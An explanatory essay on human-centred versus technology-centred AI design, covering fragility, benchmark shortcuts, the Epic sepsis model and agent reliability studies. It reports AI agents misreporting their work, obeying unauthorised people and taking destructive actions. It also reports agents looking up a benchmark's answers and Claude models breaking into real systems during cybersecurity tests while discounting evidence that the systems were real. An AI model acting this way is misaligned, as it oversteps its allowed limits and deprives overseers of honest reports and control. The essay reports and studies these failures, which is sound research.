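# Human-centred and technology-centred AI design: the argument from fragility, bias and low interpretability

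## What are technology-centred and human-centred AI design, and what is the argument?

Human-centred AI design starts with the needs, abilities and responsibilities of the people who will use an AI system or be affected by it. Its advocates contrast it with technology-centred design, in which engineers build a system to do as much as possible and then fit people and procedures to it. The contrast comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and from human–computer interaction, a related field within computer science. Researchers in those fields began applying it to AI in earnest around 2018.

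Advocates of human-centred design base their case on three failings they see in AI systems built for capability alone. Fragility is sharp or unpredictable failure when conditions differ from those of training or testing; some authors call it brittleness or vulnerability. Bias is systematic error or disadvantage that affects some groups or cases more than others. Low interpretability means that a person cannot easily understand why a system produced a given output. The advocates conclude that AI systems need people in roles that designers have planned in advance. Opponents answer that better technology will fix the failings, that human supervisors often make results worse, and that some systems work best without them.

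### One hospital alert, two designs

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure that begins when the body responds wrongly to an infection. It can kill within a few hours, but the standard test, a blood culture, takes at least eight, so clinicians usually have to act before they have the result. In *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023) asked five physicians and an intensive-care nurse about the sepsis software in their hospital's record system.

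That software, the Epic Sepsis Module, is a machine-learning model that turns the vital signs and laboratory results in the record at a given moment into a risk score. When the score passes a threshold, nurses and physicians receive an alert. This is an example of technology-centred design because it starts with what a model can predict from the record and leaves staff to fit the prediction into their work.

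All six clinicians had come to ignore the sepsis alert. In the emergency room it arrived late, because newly arrived patients have hardly any data. One physician estimated that staff who relied strictly on the tool would act three to four hours later than they would on their own judgement. The alert often fired after a doctor had already diagnosed sepsis and ordered antibiotics. Zhang and colleagues report a false positive rate of 87 per cent. Hospital policy still required a response to every alert, so nurses recorded that treatment had begun or that they had told a physician, or they silenced the alert for 15 or 30 minutes, after which it fired again. The module did contain a breakdown of the factors behind each score, but it was so deep in the menus that only one of the six knew about it. Nobody could tell from a score, whether high or low, what to do next.

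The researchers based their own prototype, SepsisLab, on how clinicians reach a diagnosis. Clinicians form hypotheses, gather data, test the hypotheses and then decide. SepsisLab helps with the steps before the final decision, which is the only step the Epic module addresses. It projects a patient's risk over the next four hours, shows the uncertainty as a shaded band around the projection, and ranks the five missing laboratory tests that would narrow the band most. Before ordering a test, such as lactate, a clinician can preview how its result might change the forecast.

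SepsisLab relies on machine learning as much as the Epic module does, and the team chose its neural network for predictive accuracy. It has not been shown to be better for patients. Six clinicians tried a prototype loaded with archived data and liked it, but this was not a trial on a ward. Zhang and colleagues also concede that a better algorithm or interface might fix the lateness, the false alarms and the missing explanations. They argue that only the lack of a usable next step comes from aiming the system at the wrong part of the work. A defender of technology-centred design could accept all of this and reply that an early and accurate alert would have pleased everyone, and several of the physicians did ask for earlier predictions. But one of them doubted that higher accuracy would change anything, since staff already could not tell how the existing score worked.

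### From training the operator to redesigning the machine

Wei Xu, a human-factors psychologist, has done more than most to apply this contrast to AI. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, dates the idea of starting design from the person to the years after the Second World War. Before the war, people got more out of a machine by training its operator better. Afterwards, engineers began to change the machine, especially the operator's interface.

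Computers made the question harder because they might take over thinking as well as labour. John McCarthy and colleagues, who coined the name "artificial intelligence" in 1955, hoped for this. Guest (2026) recounts in *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* that they believed people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it, and that they planned to start over one summer.

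Two American researchers soon proposed something else, and Tong (2026) compares their visions in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*. In 1960, J.C.R. Licklider complained that computers could only solve problems that somebody had already formulated, and he wanted them to help with formulating problems too. In his "man-computer symbiosis", people would set goals, form hypotheses and judge results, while the computer did the routine work that prepares the way for insight. He compared it to thinking with a colleague. Douglas Engelbart's 1962 report on "augmenting human intellect" reads more like an engineering programme. He treated the person, the language they use to frame ideas, the tools, the working methods and the training as a single system whose parts had to develop together. His 1968 public demonstration introduced the computer mouse, hypertext and live text editing.

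Tong sees here the beginning of a sixty-year dispute over whether AI should be a teammate or a tool. But the two men seem to agree when compared with those who hoped for autonomous machines. Both wanted augmentation, in which a machine extends what a person can do but the person still does the task, rather than automation, in which the machine does the task in the person's place.

The vocabulary of human-centred design developed gradually. Chancellor, in *Toward Practices for Human-Centered Machine Learning*, traces it to engineers of the 1970s who used the phrase "human-oriented design" to distinguish their work from purely technical projects. Xu, Dainoff and colleagues (2021), in *Transitioning to human interaction with AI systems*, present the following decade as a warning. The makers of early personal-computer software neglected ordinary users, and the problems became clear as the machines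 spread. In response, psychologists and computer scientists founded the field of human–computer interaction, with a professional group in 1982 and an annual conference from 1983. Donald Norman, a cognitive psychologist, put forward human-centred design in 1986. Xu, Dainoff and colleagues write that history seems to be repeating with AI. The parallel is reasonable but only partly supports their argument, because the graphical interfaces that made computers usable also required faster and cheaper hardware.

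By the end of the century the approach was settled enough for a standard. In ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2019), which carries the number 9241-210, human-centred design is an "approach to systems design and development that aims to make interactive systems more usable". Designers pursue that aim by concentrating on how people use the system and by applying what ergonomics knows about people. "Usable" has a technical sense here: specified users can reach specified goals effectively, efficiently and with satisfaction in a specified setting. Six principles follow the definition:

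- The design rests on an explicit understanding of users, tasks and environments.
- Users take part throughout design and development.
- Evaluation from the users' point of view drives and refines the design.
- The process is iterative.
- The design addresses the whole experience of use.
- The team combines several disciplines.

According to a note in the standard, it uses "human-centred" rather than the common "user-centred" because it also covers people who are affected by a system but do not use it. ISO reviewed and confirmed the standard in 2025. The definition and the six principles are not specific to AI, and none of the principles requires a human supervisor.

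Between 2018 and 2020 several researchers applied the approach to AI. Stanford University opened an institute for human-centred AI in 2018. In *Toward human-centered AI*, Xu (2019) urged developers to consider non-technical factors and proposed a triangular framework of technology, human factors and ethics. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, Riedl (2019) called for systems that understand people from a sociocultural perspective and help people understand the systems. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman published a framework in 2020 in which a system can be both highly automated and under a high degree of human control. Shneiderman (2021) wrote in *Human-Centered AI* that the aim is to "amplify, rather than erode, human agency".

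### Two disputed labels

"Technology-centred" is a term used mostly by critics. Xu and Dainoff (2021), in *Enabling human-centered AI*, apply it to most current AI development and blame this approach for many failures. In their longer paper of the same year, Xu and colleagues say that AI professionals mainly study algorithms and neglect useful systems. These engineers would probably describe themselves differently. They might say that they build general capability because nobody can list in advance what people will want it for.

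The critics' main evidence is the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms that involve AI. It has more than a thousand entries, including a pedestrian killed by a self-driving car, a "flash crash" set off by trading algorithms and an innocent person arrested after a facial recognition error. Xu adds that reported incidents rose by 56.4 per cent in 2024, to 233. These incidents show that AI systems do harm, but not that technology-centred design is the cause, because a count of accidents does not compare technology-centred systems with human-centred ones. Reports can also rise because AI is used more, even if each system becomes safer.

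People describe their own work as "human-centred" but mean different things by it, and Chancellor found no unifying guidelines on the term. Some researchers tie it to values such as fairness, others to methods such as interviews, and others to fields of application such as health. Chancellor starts from Gasson's definition, in which human-centred work involves considering both what designers can produce and what they should produce. She concludes that the human-centred choice is sometimes to refuse to build the system, a conclusion that many who use the label would resist.

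Companies and public bodies have added their own meanings. In the definitions that Guest collects, IBM researchers speak of amplifying human abilities and preserving human control, whereas a European Union paper speaks of fundamental rights and human dignity. She finds four themes in the literature: supporting human skills without displacing them, building values such as transparency into systems, using human performance as a benchmark for machines, and studying machines with the methods of psychology. The first and third are hard to reconcile, because a developer who tries to match human performance is working towards a machine that could replace the people whose skills it is supposed to support.

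### Guest's objection: people are in every AI system already

Guest, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University in the Netherlands, argues that AI is necessarily human-centred, because it is best seen as a relationship between people and technology in which an artefact appears to do some of people's cognitive work. By that definition, an abacus and an alarm clock both count. She first asks whether an artefact has such a relationship to human thinking. If it does, she asks how the relationship affects that thinking, and sorts the effects into three types, which can overlap.

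| Relationship | Guest's verdict | Usual effect on people's skill | Some of her examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancement | Beneficial | People gain skill | Abacus and mental arithmetic; camera and human vision |
| Replacement | Neutral | Skill stays as it was | Calculator and an adult who can already add; alarm clock and the "knocker-upper" who once woke workers for a living |
| Displacement | Harmful | People lose skill | Electronic computers and the women who calculated by hand; garment factory and tailor; language model and essay writing |

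The type depends on the person's relationship with the device, not on the device itself. A calculator does an adult no harm, but a child who uses one before learning to add may never learn, and for that child Guest classes it as displacement. She also asks how far a system hides the labour behind it, and illustrates this with the Mechanical Turk, an eighteenth-century chess "automaton" with a man concealed in the cabinet. She points out that a chatbot relies on programmers, the people whose writing became training data, and low-paid workers who refine its output.

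This usefully corrects the usual way of drawing the contrast. If people are present in every system, it is better to ask which people, in what role, and what happens to their abilities than to ask whether to include them. Guest's sorting of systems is less secure. Her definition of "displacement" includes harm, so putting a system in that category requires a judgement on which people will differ. She calls the alarm clock neutral and the electronic computer harmful, though both ended a trade. She lists an adult's use of a calculator as replacement in one place and calls it "likely enhancement" in another. She classifies essay writing with a language model, image generation and chatbot companionship as displacement, without the allowance she makes for the calculator. By her own test, a practised writer who asks a model to criticise a finished draft should have a different relationship to it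 from a pupil who has it write the essay.

### The argument in four premises

The case for human-centred AI seldom appears in one piece. Assembled from its main statements, it runs as follows.

1. AI systems built for capability alone are fragile, biased and hard to interpret.
2. More capability does not cure these failings.
3. People can supply what the systems lack.
4. Design can arrange for people to supply it.

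The fullest statement of the argument is in the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022). The US Air Force Research Laboratory had asked the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, what research was needed for AI to work alongside military personnel. A committee reviewed the literature in 2021 and named four limits of AI. AI is brittle, because it performs well only in situations covered by its programming or training data and over-generalises in new kinds of situation. Its perception is unreliable in noisy conditions. It may contain hidden biases from limited or skewed data, which can go unnoticed because the logic of a machine-learning system is hard to inspect. Finally, it has no model of cause and effect, so in the committee's view it cannot foresee events or simulate the results of an action.

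The committee then forecast that AI would remain inadequate in most novel situations "for the foreseeable future", and concluded that people would have to carry out substantial parts of certain tasks. Both steps are judgements. The conclusion also holds only if people do better than AI in those situations, and the committee gave no figures on this at that point.

The National Academies committee listed reasons for doubting human supervisors, drawn from some forty years of research on automation. People misunderstand what automated systems are doing. They grow bored when all goes well and are then overloaded in a crisis. They lose situation awareness, the grasp of what is happening and what will happen next, so they notice a fault more slowly than if they had been doing the work by hand. Correct advice from a system improves their decisions, but wrong advice makes them more likely to make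 the same error. Their manual skills fade from disuse, and newcomers may never acquire them. The committee expected all these problems to persist with more capable AI, so it did not claim to know how to design a good partnership between people and AI. It called such design "an important future research focus", so the fourth premise remains a hope and a subject for research.

Xu's lists of AI limitations show the argument growing over seven years. In his 2019 article Xu dwelt on bias: incomplete or distorted data produce biased "thinking" in a system, which may magnify prejudice and even cause physical harm. Xu (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)*, names vulnerability, bias, lack of explainability, absence of causal models and ethical concerns, and presents human-centred AI as the response. The 2026 chapter by Xu has ten entries:

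- vulnerability to situations or data unlike those of training
- limits of perception
- potential bias
- uninterpretability
- lack of causal models
- hallucination, in which a generative model produces plausible falsehoods
- a "bottleneck" in developing machine intelligence in isolation from people
- an "autonomy effect", by which Xu means the confusion, inattention and loss of skill that automation brings about in its operators
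- ethical issues such as privacy and fairness
- the inability of AI to operate independently in many complex or unfamiliar situations

Several of these are limitations in a different sense from the rest. The bottleneck entry restates the second premise, that machines cannot get past their failings alone, and the paper Xu cites for it dates from 2017, before large language models existed. The autonomy effect is a weakness in the human supervisors, so it counts against the premise that people can supply what is missing. The last entry combines a forecast, that AI will need human involvement for the foreseeable future, with a rule, that people must keep the final decision. These need separate evidence, since the rule could still stand on moral grounds if the forecast turned out to be false.

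Some of the older entries are also dated. In 2022 the National Academies committee listed natural language processing among the things that many algorithms struggled with. Xu's 2026 chapter opens by naming fluent, context-aware language as an accomplishment of GPT-5 and Gemini 3, and his entry on perception no longer includes the complaint about language. The entry on causal models has hardly changed since the committee wrote it, and the committee based it on a 2018 book, which is weak support for an unqualified claim about what the systems of 2026 cannot do.

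The most urgent version of the argument comes from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, a professional body with over 3,000 members, which issued *The AI Danger In the Making* on 5 March 2026. The statement followed a dispute in which the US government pressed the AI company Anthropic to let the Department of War use its models without constraints. The society holds that AI still cannot perform reliably in complex settings where lives are at stake. It cites recent work on AI agents that obeyed people who had no authority over them, disclosed sensitive information, took destructive actions and misreported what they had done. It adds that AI's mere presence can undermine the people who oversee it, so dangerous behaviour may go unnoticed.

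HFES asks Congress to prohibit AI in defence, aviation, healthcare, power systems and transport unless it meets certain conditions. Developers would have to show that a system performs accurately in its context of use, resists manipulation, is accountable to human decision makers, and helps the people monitoring it to understand its decisions and catch its errors. The society tells lawmakers that people oversee AI poorly and asks for systems that support them. This makes good sense only if design can repair the damage that automation does to attention and skill. The society's members do such design work for a living, which does not make them wrong but is a reason to look for evidence from other sources.

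The three sources differ on whether more capability would help, despite their similar tone. Xu writes of a bottleneck and doubts that machines can ever reproduce the higher human abilities. The National Academies committee spoke only of the foreseeable future. HFES calls the technology "immature" and expects it to keep developing. Because HFES's argument depends on this immaturity, it is the easiest of the three to defend today but also the most likely to stop applying as the technology matures.

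These three sources are not independent. Xu cites the National Academies report for his list, and HFES cites it for its account of how overseers fail. Both also cite a 2023 paper on the "ironies" of AI by the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, whose earlier work the National Academies committee had used. Their agreement reflects one research tradition that has studied pilots and process operators extensively and extended its findings to AI.

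The first premise can mean either that AI systems have the three failings or that they have them because of how people went about designing them. The committee's account of brittleness fits the first, weaker reading better, since it attributes the problem to what the training data cover. A team could follow all six ISO principles, give the nurses a display they trust, and still have a model that is wrong about patients unlike those in its training data. Human-centred design might help the nurses notice these errors, or it might lead the team to collect better data. Either benefit would count in its favour, but each needs its own evidence.

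### Supervising the system and building it from human needs

Advocates draw two conclusions from the premises, often in the same sentence. One is that a person should supervise the system, with the power to monitor, correct, override or stop it. The other is that designers should base the system on the needs, abilities and responsibilities of the people it affects. IBM's definition covers both preserving human control and meeting human needs. Xu makes human control one of eight guiding principles of human-centred AI, alongside user experience and sustainability. The ISO standard does not list supervision among its principles.

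A system can be designed around human needs and still run without human supervision. ISO's examples of interactive systems include vending machines. A team could study the buyers, test prototypes with them and refine the design over several rounds, and the machine would be human-centred even if it ran all day with nobody watching it. Lifts are similar, and Shneiderman himself counts them among his approved models for AI, as appliances that act alone within well-understood limits.

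AI can also be supervised without being human-centred in design, as the Epic alert was. Clinicians made every decision and could disagree with the alert or dismiss it, but hospital policy required them to respond each time. This was formally close human oversight, but it gave nurses more forms to fill in and physicians one more interruption, on top of the twenty or more an hour that one emergency doctor already counted.

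The two conclusions therefore depend on different facts. The case for a supervisor needs a strong form of the third premise, that the person catches the system's errors often enough to outweigh the correct outputs he or she wrongly overrules. That case weakens if machines become reliable enough or if people turn out to be poor monitors. The case for building from human needs can survive both findings, because it also draws on considerations unrelated to machine error, such as whether people keep their skills, who bears responsibility, and who gains when a machine takes over paid work. It may even count against having a supervisor. A designer who took the sepsis nurses' complaints seriously might well begin by freeing them from the duty to answer every alert, which would remove a human check on the system.

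## How fragile are AI systems, and does capability cure it?

Developers can test an AI system on only a sample of the cases it will meet, and they assume that the rest will be similar enough. When that assumption is wrong, the system can fail despite a high average score on the sample. Advocates of human-centred design hold that AI systems are fragile in this way and that making them more capable does not help. The evidence for fragility is strong, but the evidence on whether greater capability helps is more mixed and has changed a good deal since 2021.

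### How a system that tests well can fail in use

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the training examples. That process does not determine how the model will handle inputs unlike those examples. Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use, and something as ordinary as a new scanner can cause it.

Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, tested a model called PathGen-CLIP on images from five hospitals. The model compares a microscope image of tissue with two written descriptions, one of tumour and one of normal tissue, and picks the closer match. Three of the hospitals used the same type of scanner, and the researchers treated these as the model's familiar setting. The other two used different scanners and staining. Performance was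 measured by AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen tumour image a higher tumour score than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The AUC fell by about 0.25 at one of the two unfamiliar hospitals and rose slightly at the other.

Yet both new sets of images differed greatly from the familiar ones. On one statistical measure, the difference was about 130 times the normal variation at the hospital where the model failed, and about 270 times at the hospital where it still performed well. So a large shift need not harm performance. Presumably it matters whether the shift alters the features the model uses, which a general measure of difference cannot detect. The model's confidence was more informative. Where it failed, its tumour probabilities clustered around one half, and software can detect this without knowing the right diagnoses.

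A model may also learn a shortcut from the start. *Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts* (2026), following Geirhos and colleagues, defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on standard tests but fails in real conditions. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) give an example in *The Illusion of Readiness*. If most training cases that mention a productive cough and a fever are pneumonia, a model can reduce its training error by linking those words to the diagnosis, without learning to read the X-ray. Test questions with the same pattern will not reveal that the model has done this. The errors begin when patients with a cough and a fever have something else, so a shortcut often stays hidden until there is a distribution shift.

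Researchers can check whether models use shortcuts on medical exam questions by removing the information a question is supposed to test. *MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with six collections of multiple-choice questions about medical images. A panel of open models averaged 62.6 per cent on the full questions, 54.0 per cent without the image, and 29.7 per cent with only the answer options. One cue was length, since question writers tend to make the right answer longer and more specific. When the team edited 306 questions so that the right answer no longer stood out in this way, average accuracy fell by 6.6 points, although the medical content was unchanged.

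Gu and colleagues at Microsoft Research ran similar tests on stronger models. They chose 175 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. GPT-5 scored 66.3 per cent with the image and 37.7 per cent without it, while guessing would give 20 per cent. When they replaced all the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, its score without the image dropped to 20.0 per cent. GPT-5 had apparently been using familiar combinations of question and options, perhaps because its training data included some of the questions from the web.

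Beating chance without the image is not much of a fault in itself. A doctor forced to guess would also favour common diseases, and Gu and colleagues call such guessing "not unreasonable". GPT-5 plainly used the images too, since the irrelevant options raised its score to 90.9 per cent when the image was included. Another test gives stronger evidence of fragility. For 40 questions, the researchers swapped the image for one that made a different option correct, and GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3 to 51.7 per cent, though they acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to read. GPT-4o, an older model, scored only 3.4 per cent on the 175 questions without images because it usually declined to answer, which a hospital might well prefer to guessing.

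Language models can also be sensitive to wording. A model computes its response from the exact text it receives, so "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" are different inputs, even though a clerk would treat them alike. Training on many phrasings tends to make the responses similar but does not guarantee that they will be.

### The Epic sepsis model, 2018 to 2026

The sepsis alert that hospital staff had learned to ignore is the best-documented case of a fragile system in wide use. Epic Systems released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of between 0.76 and 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of only 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. At the alert threshold examined, the model missed 67 per cent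 of the patients who developed sepsis, yet it flagged 18 per cent of all patients. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, it flagged only 183 who had not received antibiotics in time.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, team member Karandeep Singh gave two reasons for the tool's lower accuracy. Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which differ between hospitals and departments. It also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, which is of little use to a clinician who has not recognised it. Worse, the model used antibiotic orders as an input. This was very likely a shortcut, because clinicians who order antibiotics for a patient with sepsis usually suspect it already.

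Part of the fall to 0.63 occurred because the Michigan team used a different definition of sepsis and excluded scores produced after a clinician had acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to patients.

Epic issued a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses a more flexible kind of model, built from many small decision trees, and hospitals can retune it on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on 227,091 patient visits in four health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. It did better at every site and every threshold, so better technology clearly reduced fragility in this case.

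Two problems remained after the improvement. First, the alert threshold needed to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases varied between sites. It was a score of 14 out of 100 at one health system and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few. Second, false alarms were common. At those thresholds, only 13 to 26 per cent of the patients flagged had sepsis, though that was roughly double the old version's share.

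The new version's apparent improvement also depends on how its performance is measured. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested it in three Boston-area hospitals without local retuning. The AUC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest relevant score. It was 0.62 when they assessed every hourly prediction of whether sepsis would follow within eight hours, with about 24 false alerts for each true one. The second method is closer to what a nurse experiences. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts, but an early false alarm could then suppress a later true one. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence after each alert, the AUC fell to 0.53, hardly better than guessing.

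Training on local data seems to help. Mass General Brigham, another Boston health system, trained the new version on about 250,000 of its own patient visits. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, then found an AUC of 0.84, calculated hour by hour, over the same eight-hour horizon, with no decline over more than five months. The two teams calculated their figures differently, so 0.62 and 0.84 are only roughly comparable. Neither study measured whether the tool saved lives.

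Both sides can use this history. Epic originally chose the wrong thing to predict, and a clinician on the design team might have caught the mistake early, which favours human-centred design. But the fixes were better labels, a stronger algorithm and local training data, and a technology-centred team could have supplied all three once it knew what was wrong.

### Fifteen agents, five runs each

A defender of capability could say that the sepsis tool, which is small by present standards, has little bearing on large language models. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents, which are language models equipped with tools so that they can act as well as answer. The Princeton team ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file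 handling and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent must change bookings or issue refunds within the airline's rules. The team used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

Every agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. Where the models allowed it, the researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in their outputs, so any variation that remained came from sources such as rounding and server load. They then disturbed the conditions in three ways:

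- GPT-4o rewrote each instruction in five ways that imitate real typing, with abbreviations, typos and sentence fragments.
- A program made tool calls fail with a probability of 20 per cent, through timeouts, server errors and the like.
- The team changed the format of data and tools without changing their content, so that a departure time of 14:00:00 might become 2:00 PM.

After each task the agent also rated its own confidence that it had succeeded.

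The team used these runs to compute scores between 0 and 1. The ranges below come from Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which combines the two benchmarks.

| Measure | Calculation | Range across 15 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed on a task, averaged over tasks | 0.55–0.87 |
| Robustness to tool faults | Accuracy with faults divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1 | 0.81–1.00 |
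| Robustness to changed formats | The same ratio, with reformatted data and tools | 0.82–1.00 |
| Robustness to rewording | The same ratio, with rewritten instructions | 0.76–0.96 |
| Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
| Discrimination | Probability that a success carries higher confidence than a failure | 0.54–0.75 |

Consistency also covers whether an agent takes similar steps each time and uses similar amounts of time and money. The team scores overall predictability as one minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, which rewards both calibration and discrimination. Overall reliability is the unweighted average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The team reports safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster.

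Suppose an agent has a 90 per cent chance of completing a certain refund correctly each time it tries. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all five succeed in a run of five is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. Under the consistency formula, the agent scores (2 × 0.9 − 1)², or 0.64, on that task. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0. Another agent might always complete the same 90 refunds out of 100 and always fail the other ten. Its average accuracy is also 90 per cent, but its consistency is 1, and its owner can find the ten bad cases and send them to a person.

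On the tracker, accuracy ranges from 16.7 to 80.0 per cent, but overall reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid progress brought small gains in reliability. The gains were moderate on the airline tasks and barely visible on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

Those two ranges make the contrast look larger than it is, because the reliability scores start high. The least accurate agent fails five tasks in six but still scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, largely because it fails the same tasks every time. It also scores well for robustness, which helps bring its overall reliability to 0.69. It is fairer to compare how far the agents fall short of a perfect score. Between the lowest-ranked agent and the highest-ranked, the failure rate falls by about 70 per cent, from 83.3 to 25.4 per cent,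 while the shortfall from perfect reliability falls by about 58 per cent, from 0.31 to 0.13. Reliability therefore improves, though less than accuracy does.

Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, and so has compliance with rules such as checking a customer's identity before changing a booking. Discrimination has lagged well behind. The most accurate agent on the tracker scores 0.54 for discrimination, so its confidence was scarcely higher when it succeeded than when it failed. Such an agent might correctly report that it gets four tasks in five right but be unable to identify which ones it got wrong. That matters for human oversight because a supervisor with limited time needs to know which outputs to check.

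Most agents also coped well with tool faults, though this test was gentle. In Rabanser and colleagues' published pseudocode, the testing program retries a faulty call up to three times, with rising odds of success, before letting the fault through. At those odds, only about one fault in ten would reach the agent, or 2 per cent of all calls. Most agents had more trouble with reworded requests, including casually typed ones, than with tool faults, which the team found odd.

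Capable agents also found shortcuts. While checking its software, the Princeton team discovered many cases of agents going straight to a website that hosted GAIA's answers. The team blocked the sites and closed two other leaks before producing the current figures. When a model looks up the answers, its score is weak evidence of how well it would handle questions whose answers it can't look up.

The study has acknowledged limits. It tested agents on only two benchmarks, a narrow sample of the work people give them, with one set of supporting software for each. Its newest models date from spring 2026, so it cannot show how the models of late 2026 behave.

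### Damaged images and a false simulation

A May 2026 test of medical models gives a more dramatic example of accuracy without robustness. *MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) degraded medical images in 40 ways, some general, such as blur and noise, and some specific to medicine, such as the streaks that metal implants leave on CT scans. Five models answered questions about the images before and after degradation. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accurate on clean images, at 67.0 per cent, but lost 36.1 points on degraded ones. The other four lost fewer than 8 points each. GPT-4o-mini scored only 50.0 per cent on clean images but was ahead on degraded ones.

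A hospital that chose its model by its scores on clean images would have chosen badly. But one collapse among five models does not show that accuracy causes fragility, and both general-purpose models, GPT-4o-mini (July 2024) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (April 2025), were old by the time of the study. Cui and colleagues also found that engineering choices made a large difference. When they adapted models to outline organs and tumours, a popular method that trains only a small set of added parameters left the models nearly twice as sensitive to image damage as retraining the whole model did. Developers can therefore gain some robustness without involving users.

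Newer models can fail in a less familiar way, by misjudging whether their surroundings are real. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions said that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had made that false. This resembles distribution shift, because the testers had not planned for these conditions. The models encountered plenty of signs that their surroundings were real, but tended to discount or misread them and carry on with the exercise.

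Lack of ability does not fully explain this. When Anthropic showed the model involved in the most serious incident the same evidence piece by piece, without the rest of the task, the model was much more likely to judge that the systems were real. Anthropic attributes the behaviour to recklessness in pursuing the task and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify continuing. A model that is better at interpreting evidence may still continue if it interprets that evidence selectively. In a simulated repeat of the incident, two newer models took harmful actions much less often, though still at rates that worried Anthropic. The company thinks changes to their training may explain the improvement.

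Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed behaviour this serious. The company had never run a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. It also believes that the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. That safeguard requires neither a model with better judgement nor human monitoring.

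### Would enough capability make the problem disappear?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs separate attention because current models are far from perfect and researchers will keep making harder benchmarks as models improve. They accept that, in principle, a good enough model would be reliable anyway, since an agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent and can be fully confident every time.

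The second part of that reply is weak. Researchers make benchmarks harder so they can keep telling models apart, but that does not make the work of an airline's refund desk any harder. For a fixed job, accuracy may rise until the remaining inconsistency hardly matters. The tracker gives this view some support, since its four most accurate agents are also its four most reliable.

A better reply is that the objection works only if "perfect accuracy" means accuracy in all the conditions that the system will meet, which nobody can measure in advance. A system can score perfectly on a test by using a shortcut that the test happens to reward. Gu and colleagues found that after they removed the shortcuts they knew of, performance still improved from one generation of models to the next, but only modestly. A developer who sees a score rise from 80 to 95 per cent cannot tell from the number alone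 whether the model understands more or has found more shortcuts.

The premise that more capability does not cure fragility is too strong, because capability has reduced fragility in sepsis prediction, in calibration and in following rules. One can still argue that the reduction is uneven, that it has generally lagged behind gains in accuracy, and that a better average score is not evidence that a system will work reliably in a particular hospital or with a particular company's customers. This is a reason for local trials before a system goes live and monitoring afterwards, and it applies equally to systems with no human supervisor.

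An improved model also has to be adopted before it can help. Wong, Currey and colleagues found that Epic's second sepsis model outperformed the first at all four health systems they studied. In August 2025, nearly three years after the second model's release, 95 health care organisations were using it and more than 100 were still using the original.

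## Where does bias come from, and can better models remove it?

A model's average accuracy does not show whether its mistakes fall evenly on different groups. When they fall unevenly, the training data may represent some groups poorly, or the developers may have chosen the wrong target, the quantity the model learns to predict. The cause may also be the setting, which includes who uses the output, on whom, and with what checks. Better engineering can do much to fix poor data, but it cannot correct a wrong target until somebody notices the mistake, and it has little effect on the setting.

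Data problems often begin before anyone trains a model. Chen, Clayton and colleagues point out in *Human-Centered Design to Address Biases in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that hospital records hold more information about patients who receive longer or more intensive care. A model trained on those records learns most about the patients who already get the most care. Labels can also vary in quality. Of 56 studies that developed algorithms for skin cancer, 20 used diagnoses that fell short of the accepted standard, and they often left out the patients' skin tone or race.

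### Predicting cost instead of need

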